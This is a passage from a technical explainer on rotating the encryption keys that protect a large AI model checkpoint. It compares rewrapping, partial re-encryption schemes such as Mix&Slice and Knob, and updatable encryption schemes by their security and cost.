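None of these operations rewraps a data key that the developer manages itself. In the running example, the developer encrypts the checkpoint before uploading it, and the cloud provider adds its own encryption on top. Changing the provider's key replaces this outer layer but leaves the developer's wrapped data key unchanged, so the developer has to rewrap that key itself.

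### What a rewrap cannot take back

Suppose an administrator learns the root key in the first year and copies the 40-byte wrapped data key. The developer finds out in the second year, creates a new root key and rewraps the data key. In the third year, the former administrator obtains the encrypted file. They can still unwrap the copied data key with the old root key and decrypt the file, because rewrapping changed neither the data key nor the 4 TB of ciphertext.

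Everspaugh and colleagues questioned whether rewrapping, the method used by Amazon and Google, "truly rotates keys". They proposed a stricter test, under which someone who has an old key and the old ciphertext should learn nothing that helps to attack the new ciphertext. Rewrapping fails this test because that person can calculate the data key. It also failed their basic tests for secrecy and protection against tampering once the attacker had any compromised key, which is one of the main situations rotation is meant to handle.

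How much this matters depends on exactly what the attacker obtained before the rewrap:

| What the attacker has | After the rewrap |
|---|---|
| One or two old shares | They are useless once the other old shares are gone |
| The old root key, but no old wrapped data key | It doesn't open the new wrapped data key |
| The old root key and the old wrapped data key | The attacker can still decrypt the file |
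| The data key | The attacker can still decrypt the file |

Rewrapping protects the checkpoint in the second row as long as every copy of the old 40-byte wrapped key is gone. Everspaugh and colleagues assumed that an attacker can get the wrapped key, because someone who takes over a customer's computer can request it from the storage server. That assumption is realistic when the wrapped key is stored beside the file. A developer could make it less likely that an attacker gets the key by storing it elsewhere, such as in the hardware security module, and allowing very few people to copy it.

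Everspaugh and colleagues proposed a different improvement, called KSS, which splits the data key in two. One part goes into the wrapped header and the other stays with the encrypted file. For a four-bit data key of 1011, the header might contain 0110 and the file 1101. Comparing them bit by bit, and writing 1 wherever they differ, gives 1011. A rewrap flips the same randomly chosen bits in both parts, say the second and the fourth. The header part becomes 0011 and the file part 1000, which still combine to 1011. This is a share refresh with two shares. An attacker who opened the old header and later copies the new file part gets the wrong key, 1110, by combining them.

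KSS also addresses tampering. Anyone who knows the data key can use it to encrypt altered weights, perhaps with a hidden backdoor, and produce valid tags for every segment. The developer would then unwrap the data key and decrypt the altered file without an error, even after a rewrap. KSS therefore adds a hash to the wrapped header that ties the header to the original contents, so a file with different weights fails the check. Everspaugh and colleagues found that these changes would have almost no effect on speed.

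But KSS keeps the same data key, so an attacker who obtained both parts at the same time can still read the file after any number of rewraps. To prevent that key from decrypting the stored copy, the developer has to re-encrypt all 4 TB, either by decrypting the file and encrypting it again or by having the storage server convert the ciphertext.

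## What does it cost to re-encrypt the weights, in whole or in part?

The simplest way to re-encrypt the checkpoint is to read all 4 TB, decrypt it with the old data key, encrypt it with a new one and write it all back. A computer can do this one 64 MiB segment at a time, so it never has to hold the whole model in memory or save unencrypted weights to disk.

### Rewriting all 4 TB

Encryption itself is unlikely to be the slow part. *Mix&Slice for Efficient Access Revocation on Outsourced Data* (Bacis, De Capitani di Vimercati et al.) reports 2.5 GB/s on an eight-core server processor for a technique that runs the same data through AES eight times. That implies about 20 GB/s for a single pass, or 10 GB/s for a job that both decrypts and encrypts. Computing GCM's tags would lower these speeds somewhat.

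The network is slower. High-end machines in Amazon's cloud have connections of up to 50 gigabits per second (6.25 GB/s), according to Bacis and colleagues. At that speed, one machine that sends and receives at the same time needs about 11 minutes to transfer the checkpoint.

| Connection | One 4 TB checkpoint | A thousand checkpoints |
|---|---|---|
| 100 megabits per second | 3.7 days | 10 years |
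| 1 gigabit per second | 9 hours | 1 year |
| 50 gigabits per second | 11 minutes | 7.4 days |
| Sixteen machines at 50 gigabits per second each | 40 seconds | 11 hours |

These times assume that the storage system can keep up, which is the least certain part of the estimate. If it delivers only 1 GB/s, the checkpoint takes 67 minutes however fast the network is.

### Is the file too big to re-encrypt?

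Cryptographers who design alternatives usually assume that rewriting large files is impractical. *Fast and Secure Updatable Encryption* (Boyd, Davies and colleagues) accepts that it is feasible on a local drive or server, but calls it "practically infeasible" once a customer has handed the data to a cloud provider, because bandwidth costs much more than computation. *Practical Active Revocation* (Contiu, Réveillère and Rivière, 2020) estimates that re-encryption would take 2.8 days for 43.3 TB of satellite images and 8.6 days for 132 TB of genetic data.

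Those estimates are for five two-core servers on one-gigabit connections, which together would process about 180 MB per second. A single machine with a 50-gigabit connection could move the satellite images in under two hours and the genetic data in about six.

The premise holds for a company that keeps its files with a provider and reaches them over an office connection. It is much weaker for an AI developer, which needs powerful computers close to its weights anyway. A server reads 4 TB each time it loads the model, and a training job writes 4 TB each time it saves a checkpoint of this size. Re-encrypting the file takes about as much traffic as one load and one save, so a developer that saved a thousand checkpoints during training can write them all again.

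### What the transfer time leaves out

A careful developer also checks the new file before deleting the old one, by reading it back, decrypting it and comparing its hash with one recorded when the training job first saved the checkpoint. Checking GCM's tags alone would miss a bit flipped by a memory fault between decrypting a segment and encrypting it again, because the new tag would be valid for the wrong weights. The hash check requires reading another 4 TB, so the job takes about 21 minutes instead of 11.

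The old file has to stay in place until the check succeeds, and most developers would want to keep it a little longer. The table gives a rough cost for re-encrypting one checkpoint, using assumed prices chosen to show which items matter.

| Item | Amount | Assumed price | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine time | 21 minutes | $20 an hour | $7 |
| Reading, writing and rereading 59,605 segments | About 180,000 requests | 1 cent per thousand | $2 |
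| Keeping the old copy for a week | 4 TB | $20 per terabyte per month | $19 |

The total is $28 per checkpoint, or $28,000 for a thousand, which is very little compared with the cost of training a model. If the data has to leave the provider's network, reading the file twice would add $400 per checkpoint, assuming a charge of $50 per terabyte. For a developer with its own disks, free space may matter more than money. Rewriting a thousand checkpoints fifty at a time takes 200 TB of free space, instead of the 4 PB needed to rewrite them all at once.

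Copies elsewhere add more work. The developer must send the new ciphertext to every site that holds a replica, which takes nine hours per checkpoint over a one-gigabit link. Backups on tape are slower still, because someone has to fetch the tapes and load them. A drive that runs at 400 MB/s takes almost three hours to read 4 TB and as long again to write it. (Finding all the copies is a separate problem.)

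The most serious drawback of re-encryption may be that it exposes the keys and weights to theft. During the job, the machine holds both data keys, and all the unencrypted weights pass through its memory. An intruder who copies the new 32-byte key can read the new file later, without staying for the full 11 minutes. With a thousand checkpoints, the shareholders would have to approve unwrapping a thousand data keys, and an intruder might have a week to steal them. The developer can reduce this risk by working in batches, on freshly installed machines that can connect only to the storage system and the hardware security module.

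Contiu and colleagues run the work in memory protected by Intel's SGX, so the cloud provider can't see the keys. They expect later designs to fix the known flaws in SGX.

### Making every piece necessary

If re-encrypting all the weights is too slow or too risky, the developer might re-encrypt only a small part. Re-encrypting one ordinary segment would achieve almost nothing, because a thief with the old data key could still decrypt the other 59,604 segments and would be missing only about 34 million of two trillion weights. The model would probably still work after a little retraining.

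Partial re-encryption therefore needs a way to make the whole file unreadable when any piece is missing. The cryptographer Ronald Rivest introduced such a method, the all-or-nothing transform, in 1997. His version works like this:

1. Pick a random inner key and encrypt every block of the file with it.
2. Compute a short hash of each encrypted block.
3. Combine all the hashes with the inner key and attach the result, called the tail, to the end of the file.

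Suppose three blocks have the hashes 0110, 1011 and 0001, and the inner key is 1001. The computer combines values by writing a 1 in each position where an odd number of them have a 1, and a 0 everywhere else. The three hashes combine to 1100, and combining that with the inner key gives a tail of 0101. Anyone with the whole file can compute the hashes, combine them with the tail and get back 1001. Someone who is missing the second block doesn't know its hash, so all 16 inner keys remain possible.

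The transform keeps nothing secret by itself, because anyone with the complete output can reverse it. The developer therefore encrypts one block a second time, under an outer key that only authorized people have. To revoke someone's access, the developer re-encrypts only that block under a new outer key. A person who has only the old outer key can no longer read the block, compute its hash or find the inner key.

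### Saving the key instead of the file

Someone who opened the file before the change may have saved the 32-byte inner key. If so, they can now download the ciphertext and decrypt everything except the one block that the developer re-encrypted. Myers and Shull (2018), in *Practical Revocation and Key Rotation*, call this attack key-scraping. It also defeats rewrapping. An employee with access to a thousand checkpoints could save all the keys in a 32 KB file and download the 4 PB of ciphertext later.

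Contiu and colleagues accepted part of this problem. Their system, Knob, applies Rivest's transform and adds an outer layer of encryption to one randomly chosen block, typically a few hundred kilobytes to a few megabytes long. A second transform hides which block it is until the user has downloaded the whole file. This keeps someone who expects to lose access from simply collecting that block from each file. They have to download half of a file on average before they get the block, and they can't tell when they have it.

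The time it takes to revoke someone's access depends on the number of files, not their size. With 256 KB blocks, Contiu and colleagues processed 1,000 files in 7.5 seconds and 100,000 files in 11 minutes, on the same five small servers that would have needed days for a full rewrite. Reading a file took 18% longer than with ordinary encryption, and writing took 11% longer. The design assumes that the storage provider keeps no old versions of these blocks.

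Knob doesn't protect a file from someone who has already read all of it. Contiu and colleagues argue that this hardly matters, since such a person could have kept the file. Their argument is reasonable for a customer who downloads satellite images to an office computer, but much less so for model weights. An engineer may load a 4 TB model at work every day and have no chance of carrying it out of the building unnoticed, but could easily take the inner key.

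Knob would still help with the checkpoints that the engineer never loaded. Suppose a departing engineer had access to 1,000 checkpoints and loaded ten of them. The developer could protect the other 990 by rewriting about 250 MB in total. Re-encrypting the ten in full would then take under two hours on one fast machine. With ordinary envelope encryption, the same engineer might have copied all 1,000 data keys without downloading any files.

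### Mixing and slicing

In *Mix&Slice*, Bacis, De Capitani di Vimercati and colleagues (2016) removed the inner key. Their method uses only the ordinary data key, which they assume the departing user knows, and makes every part of the ciphertext depend on every other part.

AES encrypts 16 bytes at a time and can't decrypt them correctly if any are missing. Mix&Slice treats those 16 bytes as four pieces of 4 bytes each. With 16 pieces, numbered 0 to 15, mixing takes two rounds:

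1. AES encrypts neighboring pieces together: 0 to 3, 4 to 7, 8 to 11 and 12 to 15.
2. AES encrypts the results again in new groups, each with one piece from every earlier group: 0, 4, 8 and 12 together, then 1, 5, 9 and 13, and so on.

If one piece of the final result is missing, one group from the second round can't be decrypted. That group contained one piece from each first-round group, so none of those can be decrypted either, and all 16 pieces are lost. Each further round multiplies the number of interdependent pieces by four. Each intermediate result is as large as the original data, so there is no short value for an attacker to extract.

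Mixing 4 TB as a single unit would be unwieldy, so the method divides the file into equal units, called macro-blocks, and mixes each one separately. It then puts the first 4-byte piece of every macro-block in the first fragment, the second piece in the second fragment, and so on. Each fragment therefore holds part of every macro-block, so losing one makes the entire file unreadable.

Each time the developer revokes someone's access, it downloads one fragment chosen at random, encrypts it under a new key and uploads it over the old version. Authorized users get the new key, from which they can calculate all the earlier ones, so they need to store only the latest. Unlike a full rewrite, this never exposes the plain weights, because the fragment is still mixed and encrypted underneath.

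For the checkpoint, the size of a fragment depends on the size of the macro-blocks:

| Macro-block | AES rounds | Size of one fragment |
|---|---|---|
| 4 KiB | 5 | 3.9 GB |
| 256 KiB | 8 | 61 MB |
| 1 GiB | 14 | 15 KB |

With 256 KiB macro-blocks, the developer could replace a fragment over a one-gigabit connection in about a second, compared with nine hours for the whole file.

Someone with the old data key could try to guess the missing piece. This looks feasible when the piece is only 4 bytes (32 bits), although Bacis and colleagues call the effort prohibitive even when the missing part is small. Each macro-block then has 4.3 billion possibilities. Testing one takes about eight AES operations, one per round, because the attacker can calculate everything that doesn't depend on the guess once and reuse it. The attacker can recognize the right guess because real weights are easy to tell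 from random noise. At the AES speed implied above, the eight-core processor would need less than half a minute per macro-block and about 13 years for all 15 million. A thousand such processors would finish within five days. With 1 GiB macro-blocks, there are fewer than 4,000 to solve, and a single processor could do it in about two days.

Contiu and colleagues also criticized Mix&Slice for offering less protection than AES itself. Using 64-bit pieces instead of 32-bit ones makes guessing about four billion times harder, but raises the number of rounds for a 256 KiB macro-block from eight to 15. The later paper by Bacis and colleagues adds versions based on hash functions, which allow pieces of up to 512 bits. A developer storing something as valuable as model weights should use pieces of at least 64 bits.

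### How much would a leaver have to save?

A user who expects to lose access could also try to get around Mix&Slice by saving some of the fragments in advance. If they keep half of them, or 2 TB, they have a 50% chance of holding the one that the developer rewrites. Their chance of holding every rewritten fragment halves with each further rewrite, to about 3% after five in total. It therefore seems that an attacker has to keep most of the file to be confident of reading it.

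But the later paper by Bacis and colleagues analyzes a far more efficient method. The user can combine all the fragments into an erasure code, the kind of data that storage systems use to rebuild what was on a failed disk. For example, if the fragments are the three numbers from the earlier example, 0110, 1011 and 0001, combining them gives 1100. If the developer rewrites the second fragment, the user combines 0110, 0001 and 1100 to get back the original, 1011. The user can recover either of the other two fragments the same way.

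For the checkpoint, this code is 61 MB, the size of one fragment. Anyone who saved it along with the data key can undo the developer's rewriting of any single fragment. With 1 GiB macro-blocks, the code shrinks to 15 KB, which is nearly as easy to smuggle out as a key. Computing the code requires access to the whole encrypted file, which anyone who loads the model has.

Re-encrypting a small portion of the file makes it unintelligible to people who have lost access only if they saved less than the developer rewrites. *Mix&Slice* (Rosa, 2025), an encyclopedia entry by one of the designers, describes re-encrypting a small portion as enough. To deal with people who saved more, the designers suggest rewriting more than one fragment at a time. The table shows what a person who once loaded the model must have saved to read the stored file after re-encryption.

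| What the developer rewrites | What the person must have saved | What they can read |
|---|---|---|
| The wrapped data key, 40 bytes | The data key, 32 bytes | Everything |
| One 64 MiB block, with Rivest's transform | The inner key, 32 bytes | Everything except that block |
| One Mix&Slice fragment, 61 MB | The data key and a 61 MB code | Everything |
| 1% of the Mix&Slice fragments, 40 GB | The data key and a 40 GB code | Everything |
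| The whole file, 4 TB | The old file, 4 TB | The old file |

The same limit applies to any partial method. If the developer changes only a small part of the ciphertext, an error-correcting code of similar size, or at most about twice as large, is enough to reverse the change. This includes Myers and Shull's scheme, which was designed to resist key-scraping. The number of changes it makes is proportional to the security level but grows only with the logarithm of the file's length, so a file a thousand times longer than 4 GB needs only about a third more changes. For the checkpoint, with 128-bit security, that formula gives roughly 4,800 changes before any constant factor. If each change affects one 16-byte block, the scheme rewrites less than 100 KB. This is efficient, but a leaver could fit an error-correcting code for that much data in an email attachment.

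A developer using partial re-encryption should therefore rewrite more data than anyone could have copied unnoticed. If its monitoring would catch a 10 GB transfer, rewriting 40 GB leaves some margin and takes about five minutes over a one-gigabit-per-second connection. Rewriting does not help against someone who has already copied the whole encrypted file and the data key.

### The price of every load

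Partial re-encryption makes rotation faster but loading slower. With 256 KiB macro-blocks, a computer must undo eight rounds of AES whenever it loads the model. At the 2.5 GB/s that Bacis and colleagues measured, loading 4 TB takes about 27 minutes on the eight-core processor. With ordinary encryption, the same processor could keep up with a 50-gigabit connection and finish in 11 minutes. The method therefore adds 16 minutes to every load to avoid a rewrite that takes 21 minutes, including the check. If the developer loads the model more often than it changes the data key, a full rewrite takes less time overall.

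More processor cores would shrink the difference. Bacis and colleagues point out that Amazon's machines with 50-gigabit connections have up to 192 cores, enough to make the network the bottleneck again. In their own tests, over a 100-megabit-per-second connection, the network was always the bottleneck. On slow connections like this one, the extra computation adds almost no time. With one rewrite for every 50 reads, Mix&Slice gave higher throughput than full rewriting for all files larger than 4 MB.

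Memory is another difficulty. If the storage system keeps each fragment as a separate object, a computer can't decrypt the first macro-block until it has at least part of every fragment. For an undivided 4 TB file, that means holding 4 TB in memory. Bacis and colleagues suggest splitting large files into parts of about a gigabyte, so a computer can fetch and decrypt one part at a time. The checkpoint would then have about 4,000 parts, and the developer would have to rewrite a fragment in each. The storage system can instead keep the macro-blocks in order, which makes loading simple but scatters the 4-byte pieces of a fragment over the whole disk.

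Contiu and colleagues found Knob 3.5 times as fast as Mix&Slice for reading and 7.6 times as fast for writing, excluding network time. Knob also needs only one block in memory at a time, but it is weak against anyone who saved the inner key.

For a model in daily use, a full rewrite is simpler and more secure. Mix&Slice makes more sense for old checkpoints that the developer rarely loads and can reach only over a slow connection, if the developer uses 64-bit pieces and rewrites enough of them.

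## Can stored ciphertext be moved to a new key without decrypting it?

A full rewrite passes all the unencrypted weights and both data keys through some machine's memory. If an outside company stores the file, the 4 TB also has to be sent to that machine and back. Cryptographers have worked since the 1990s on encryption that avoids both problems. The developer sends the storage server a short number, which the server uses to convert the ciphertext from the old key to the new one. This process reveals nothing about the weights to the server.

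One approach is proxy re-encryption, a form of public-key encryption in which a third party (the proxy) converts ciphertext from one recipient's key to another's. The other is updatable encryption, which is symmetric and can change the encryption of the contents themselves.

### Swapping the key inside a wrapped data key

Blaze, Bleumer and Strauss, in *Divertible Protocols and Atomic Proxy Cryptography* (1998), had uses such as forwarding encrypted mail in mind, but their scheme can also move a wrapped data key from an old root key a to a new root key b. Everyone knows a prime p and a number g. The public key that belongs to a is gᵃ. To wrap a data key m, a computer picks a random number k and calculates two values modulo p:

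- c₁ = m × gᵏ
- c₂ = (gᵃ)ᵏ = gᵃᵏ

Whoever holds a can raise c₂ to the power 1/a, which gives gᵏ, and divide c₁ by that to get m.

The root key affects only c₂. A proxy could replace the old root key a with the new one b by raising c₂ to the power 1/a and then to the power b, but it would need both keys. Blaze and his co-authors merged the two steps. The proxy gets a single number, the conversion key b/a, and raises c₂ to that power. The result is gᵇᵏ, the same value c₂ would have had if the data key had originally been wrapped for b.

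The earlier toy example works here too, with the prime 389, g = 16, a root key of 42, a data key of 55 and k = 2. Exponents are taken modulo 97.

1. The public key is 16⁴², or 25. The wrapped data key is c₁ = 55 × 16² = 76 and c₂ = 25² = 236.
2. The new root key is 29. The conversion key is 29/42, which is 3, because 3 × 42 = 126, or 29 modulo 97.
3. The proxy computes 236³ = 335 and leaves c₁ at 76.
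4. The holder of the new root key needs 1/29, which is 87 modulo 97. Raising 335 to the power 87 gives 256, and 76 ÷ 256 is 55, the data key.

The proxy does one exponentiation and never holds the data key or either root key. Blaze and colleagues showed that recovering the message from the ciphertext, the public keys and the conversion keys is at least as hard as the Diffie-Hellman problem, which is closely related to the discrete logarithm problem. They concluded that users could safely publish their conversion keys.

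### Why the old key and the conversion key must never meet

Anyone with the conversion key can also move a data key wrapped for the new root key back to the old one. The inverse of 3 modulo 97 is 65, so raising 335 to the power 65 reverses the conversion and gives 236.

Worse, a dishonest proxy and either key holder can together work out the other holder's key. The holder of the new root key divides 29 by 3 to get 42, and the holder of the old one multiplies 42 by 3 to get 29. Blaze and colleagues acknowledged this and said the two key holders must trust each other.

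That may be reasonable for colleagues who forward each other's mail, but it is a bad assumption for a developer who replaces the root key because someone stole it. The thief has the old root key, 42, so publishing the conversion key, 3, would also reveal the new root key. Conversion keys also multiply together, so a thief with the first year's root key and every conversion key since can calculate the current root key.

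Ateniese, Fu and colleagues (2005), in *Improved Proxy Re-Encryption Schemes with Applications to Secure Distributed Storage*, made the conversion run in one direction only. They used a pairing, a function e that takes two powers of g and multiplies their exponents. It turns gˣ and gʸ into Zˣʸ, where Z belongs to a different set of numbers. In the simplest of their pairing schemes:

- the wrapped data key is gᵃᵏ together with m × Zᵏ
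- the conversion key is g raised to the power b/a, which the holder of a can make from the public key gᵇ
- the proxy applies the pairing to gᵃᵏ and the conversion key, and gets Zᵇᵏ
- the holder of b raises that to the power 1/b, gets Zᵏ, and divides to find m

A thief with the old root key, a, can raise this conversion key to the power a, but the result is gᵇ, which is already public. The proxy and the holder of b can together compute g raised to the power 1/a. This lets them unwrap every key the proxy could have converted, but doesn't reveal a. It does little harm in rotation, because the new root key is supposed to open the same files.

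With the pairing, the proxy can convert a ciphertext only once, because the pairing accepts only powers of g and the converted value is a power of Z. A developer who rotates keys every year could use this method only for the first rotation. This limit didn't affect Ateniese and colleagues because they built a system for sharing files. In their system, the stored keys stay under one master key, whose secret half the owner keeps offline, and a server converts a copy for each authorized reader on request.

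### Why the proxy converts only the wrapped key

In that file system, AES encrypts the contents and the proxy converts only the wrapped AES key, because converting the contents directly would be too slow. With the larger of two parameter sizes, the server took 26.7 milliseconds to convert one 16-byte AES key. The checkpoint has 250 billion 16-byte pieces, so converting all of them at that rate would take about 210 years. Ateniese and colleagues found no discernible slowdown when they read a 40 MB file with a single wrapped key, but reads became prohibitively slow when they gave every 8 KB block its own key.

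For a large file, proxy re-encryption is effectively a rewrap that an untrusted machine can perform. Like any rewrap, it does not protect the file from someone who saved the data key.

### Changing the mask on the weights

In 2013, Boneh, Lewi, Montgomery and Raghunathan proposed updatable encryption, which changes the encryption of the contents. Like AES in GCM mode, their method hides each block of the file by adding a random-looking mask, which a computer calculates from the data key and the block's number. With AES, the masks for two different keys have no usable relationship. Boneh and his co-authors replaced AES with a function F whose masks add up when the keys do:

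F(k₁, i) + F(k₂, i) = F(k₁ + k₂, i)

Stored ciphertext can be moved to a new key without decrypting it if each block i is masked by adding F(k, i), where k is the data key and F is a key-homomorphic pseudorandom function, meaning that F(a, i) + F(b, i) = F(a + b, i). To change the key from k to k′, the developer sends the server the difference k′ − k, called the update token. The server adds F(k′ − k, i) to block i, which changes the mask from F(k, i) to F(k′, i).

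In the toy example below, F multiplies the key by a public number for each block, modulo 97. The old data key is 35, the new one is 50 and the token is 15.

| | Block 1 | Block 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Public number | 10 | 23 |
| Plain value | 12 | 70 |
| Mask under the old key, 35 | 59 | 29 |
| Old ciphertext | 71 | 2 |
| Added by the server, using the token, 15 | 53 | 54 |
| New ciphertext | 27 | 56 |

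Under the new key, the masks are 15 and 83. Subtracting them from 27 and 56 gives 12 and 70 again, modulo 97.

Plain multiplication offers no security, because anyone who guesses one block can divide to find the key. Real schemes need a function that is hard to reverse. Everspaugh and colleagues built one from elliptic curves for their scheme ReCrypt. It hashes the block number to a point on the curve and adds that point to itself k times, so finding k means solving a discrete logarithm. Lattice-based schemes instead keep the multiplication but add a small random error to every result.

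ReCrypt also repaired two weaknesses in the earlier scheme. Everspaugh and colleagues found a gap in that scheme's security proof, which they thought probably could not be fixed without changing the scheme. The earlier scheme also had no protection against tampering. In the toy example, anyone who adds 5 to the stored 27 changes the plain value from 12 to 17, and the owner cannot detect the change.

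### One scheme in full

Boneh, Eskandarian and colleagues, in *Improving Speed and Security in Updatable Encryption Schemes* (2020), extended ReCrypt to work with lattices. Their version has two parts, a short header and a long body. To encrypt the checkpoint, the developer's computer does the following:

1. It picks a random data key k and computes a hash of the plain file.
2. It encrypts k and the hash together with AES under the root key. This is the header, which takes up 80 bytes.
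3. It adds the mask F(k, i) to each block i. This is the body.

To move the checkpoint to new keys:

1. The developer downloads the header and decrypts it with the old root key.
2. The developer picks a new data key k′ and encrypts it, with the same hash, under the new root key.
3. The developer sends the server this new header and the difference k′ − k.
4. The server adds F(k′ − k, i) to every block and replaces the old header.
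5. The server deletes the old header, the old body and the token.

A reader decrypts the header, subtracts the masks, and compares the hash of the result with the one in the header. Because each update carries the hash forward, this comparison also detects mistakes a server made during an update.

With a split root key, three shareholders would have to approve opening the old header, just as they would for a rewrap. The difference is that the server then changes all 4 TB, though it has received only about 15 KB more, the length of k′ − k in the lattice version. (The header can be much shorter because it only needs to hold a random seed from which a computer can calculate k.)

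In the lattice version, each update adds a little error. To keep this error out of the data, a typical 60-bit block holds 44 bits of the file and 16 bits of padding, which is enough for about 128 updates. The padding makes the body 36% larger, so the checkpoint would grow from 4 TB to about 5.5 TB.

The errors also slightly weaken the protection against tampering, because someone can change the lowest bits of the ciphertext and the file will still decrypt correctly. An attacker who can submit altered files and see which ones decrypt could estimate how many updates a file has been through. Boneh and colleagues worry about this for databases in which the number of yearly updates would reveal a person's age. The number of updates to a model checkpoint reveals nothing comparable, so the weakness hardly matters here.

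### One token per file or one for all

The scheme above needs a separate token for every file, because each file has its own data key and the developer has to open each header. A thousand checkpoints would need a thousand headers and a thousand tokens. In the lattice version, these would total only about 15 MB, but the developer would have to open all thousand headers with the root key.

Other schemes need only one token for everything stored under a key, so the developer can delete the old key as soon as the token exists, rather than when the last header is done. Such schemes are harder to design than they look. Lehmann's *Updatable Encryption & Key Rotation* (2019) lists a very lightweight one that Everspaugh and colleagues had proposed. It XORs the root key with each file's data key, giving a 1 wherever their bits differ, and stores the result beside the file.

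Suppose the root key is 1011 and a data key is 0110, so the stored value is 1101. The new root key is 0011. The token, 1000, marks the bits where the two root keys differ, and the server combines it with the stored value to get 0101. A thief who has the old root key and the old stored value can work out the data key, 0110, then combine it with the new stored value to get the new root key, 0011. The thief can then open every file under the new key, including files created after the theft.

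Lehmann and Tackmann's scheme RISE (2018) avoids this. It resembles Blaze and colleagues' conversion but mixes fresh randomness into every ciphertext at each update. According to Lehmann, the owner needs one exponentiation to make a token for all files, compared with two per file in ReCrypt. The server still has to do exponentiations for all the data.

In *RISE and SHINE*, Boyd, Davies and colleagues (2019) reduced the server's work to one exponentiation per block. Their scheme, SHINE, encrypts a block with one exponentiation and one permutation, a reversible scrambling of the data.

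A single token is convenient, but losing it is more dangerous because it affects every file instead of one. A thief who copied an old checkpoint that the developer has since deleted can use each later token to update the copy, and any current key that leaks will then open it. *Revisiting Updatable Encryption* proposes ciphertexts that expire, so tokens issued after a chosen epoch don't work on them. A developer could use this for a checkpoint with a known retirement date.

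### What the schemes promise after a leak

Cryptographers define the security of updatable encryption through a game. An attacker submits two messages of the same length, receives an encryption of one of them and has to guess which. In the version Lehmann describes, the attacker may also take keys and tokens from any epochs, except combinations that decrypt the ciphertext by design. A scheme is secure if no feasible attacker guesses noticeably better than chance.

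This gives the developer post-compromise security, meaning that a leaked old key does not help an attacker read the updated file, and forward security, meaning that a leaked new key does not help an attacker read an old copy. Lehmann and Tackmann wrote in their paper that the game covered only freshly encrypted files, not updated ones, but Lehmann corrected this in a talk, saying that it covers both.

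In a stricter game, the attacker receives an updated version of one of two stored files and must tell which file it came from. Preventing such matches is important for hospital records, where someone who can link old and new entries may infer a diagnosis from what changed. It has little value for a checkpoint, because whoever runs the storage server can see which file was just replaced. Lehmann notes that schemes with this stronger guarantee are much less efficient for large files, so a developer storing weights can reasonably do without it.

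The exception in the game, for combinations that open the file by design, deserves more attention than the guarantee. The most important combinations involve the update token:

| What the attacker has | Can they read the weights? |
|---|---|
| Old keys and the new file | No |
| New keys and the old file | No |
| Old keys and the old file | Yes |
| New keys, the token and the old file | Yes, by updating the file as the server would |
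| Old keys, the token and the new file | Yes, by reversing the update |

According to *QUICKeR* (Lim, Goh and colleagues, 2024), the last row applies to ReCrypt, SHINE and both schemes that Boneh and colleagues proposed in 2020. In the toy example, a former employee who saved the data key 35 and later finds the token 15 adds them and gets 50. Newer schemes prevent the reversal, but *QUICKeR* points out that these schemes rely on public-key operations that are much slower for large files.

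The third row shows why the server has to delete the old file. No token can change a copy that the server has kept. Boneh and colleagues say that the owner must trust the cloud provider to delete the old file, and that the same is true when the owner rewrites the file.

The token adds little risk if the provider is dishonest, because such a provider could keep the old file anyway. It adds more risk if the provider is honest but careless. A leftover 4 TB file is fairly easy to notice and costs money every month, but a token of 15 KB or less could sit in a log or a nightly backup for years. Anyone with that token and an old data key could undo the whole update.

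### Adding layers of ordinary AES

The other scheme that Boneh and colleagues proposed in 2020 needs no special mathematics. At each update the server leaves the existing encryption in place and encrypts the whole file again on top of it. The work lies in keeping track of the keys:

1. The developer downloads the header and decrypts it to find the key of the current outer layer.
2. The developer picks a new layer key and a new history key, then encrypts the previous layer key, along with any previous history key, under the new history key. This makes a short history record.
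3. The developer puts the new layer key and the new history key in a new header, encrypted under the new root key.
4. The server receives the new header, the history record and the new layer key. It encrypts the old ciphertext and the history record together with the new layer key.

A reader with the root key opens the header, removes the outer layer, finds the history record, and uses it to get the key to the layer below. The reader repeats this until the weights are fully decrypted.

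The server has the layer keys it has used, but it can't decrypt the weights without the original data key, which the developer never sent it. A former employee who saved the data key in the first year would need the layer key from every update since then to read the current file.

Each update adds only 48 bytes. The scheme reserves that space in advance and fills it with random-looking padding, so the file's length doesn't reveal how many times it has been updated. For the checkpoint, the server would encrypt each layer in segments, as GCM requires. If it derived the segment keys from a single layer key, the whole file would still need only one token.

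Layered files get slower to read with each update. In Boneh and colleagues' tests on 32 KB messages, they were still faster to decrypt than lattice-based files until they had gone through about 50 updates. Boneh and colleagues recommend layers for data that will be updated 10 or 20 times in its lifetime, and lattices for data that will be updated more often than that. They recommend ReCrypt only for data that needs frequent updates and whose age must stay secret.

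### How long would 4 TB take?

Lim and colleagues timed these schemes on a small cloud machine. With layers of AES, updating 10 MB took 3.39 milliseconds. The checkpoint is 400,000 times as large, so updating it would take 400,000 × 0.00339 = 1,356 seconds, or about 23 minutes. The table applies the same calculation to the other results. For SHINE and ReCrypt, it scales up from the times for 10 KB messages, because those schemes were too slow for Lim and colleagues to test on larger ones. The last column uses the speeds that Boneh and colleagues measured on one core of a faster desktop processor.

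| Method | Encrypt | Update | Decrypt | Update, faster processor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary AES | 20 minutes | 73 minutes | 54 minutes | 30 minutes |
| Layers of AES | 20 minutes | 23 minutes | 11 hours | 18 minutes |
| Lattice-based masks | 22 hours | 18 hours | 20 hours | 14 hours |
| SHINE | 170 years | 1.8 years | 10 years | Not tested |
| ReCrypt | 21 years | 19 years | 20 years | 11 months |

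Moving a file encrypted with ordinary AES to a new key means decrypting it and encrypting it again. Adding a layer of encryption under the new key is faster because it skips the decryption.

The ReCrypt figures differ by a factor of about 20 between the two machines, so they depend heavily on the software as well as the scheme. Everspaugh and colleagues reported 116 kB per second for their prototype. At that speed the checkpoint would take 13 months, which is close to the figure for the faster processor, so about a year of processor time is a fair estimate.

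A company that trains large models could manage a year of processor time, because the work divides easily and a thousand cores could finish it in about nine hours. But ReCrypt decrypts about as slowly as it updates, so the developer would need about another year of processor time whenever it loaded the model. Everspaugh and colleagues themselves recommended ReCrypt only for short messages.

The lattice scheme is much closer to practical. If 192 cores shared the work evenly, they could decrypt the checkpoint in under seven minutes, less time than the file takes to arrive over a 50-gigabit connection. The larger file size would be a bigger problem, because transferring 5.5 TB takes nearly 15 minutes instead of 11. With layers of AES, the same cores would need less than four minutes to decrypt the checkpoint at the speed Lim and colleagues measured.

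### Rotating keys while people use the files

An update that takes 20 minutes or more can also interfere with people using the model. Someone who loads it during the update might receive some segments encrypted under the old key and some under the new one. If someone saves a new version of a file during the update, the server might overwrite it with a re-encrypted copy of the old version.

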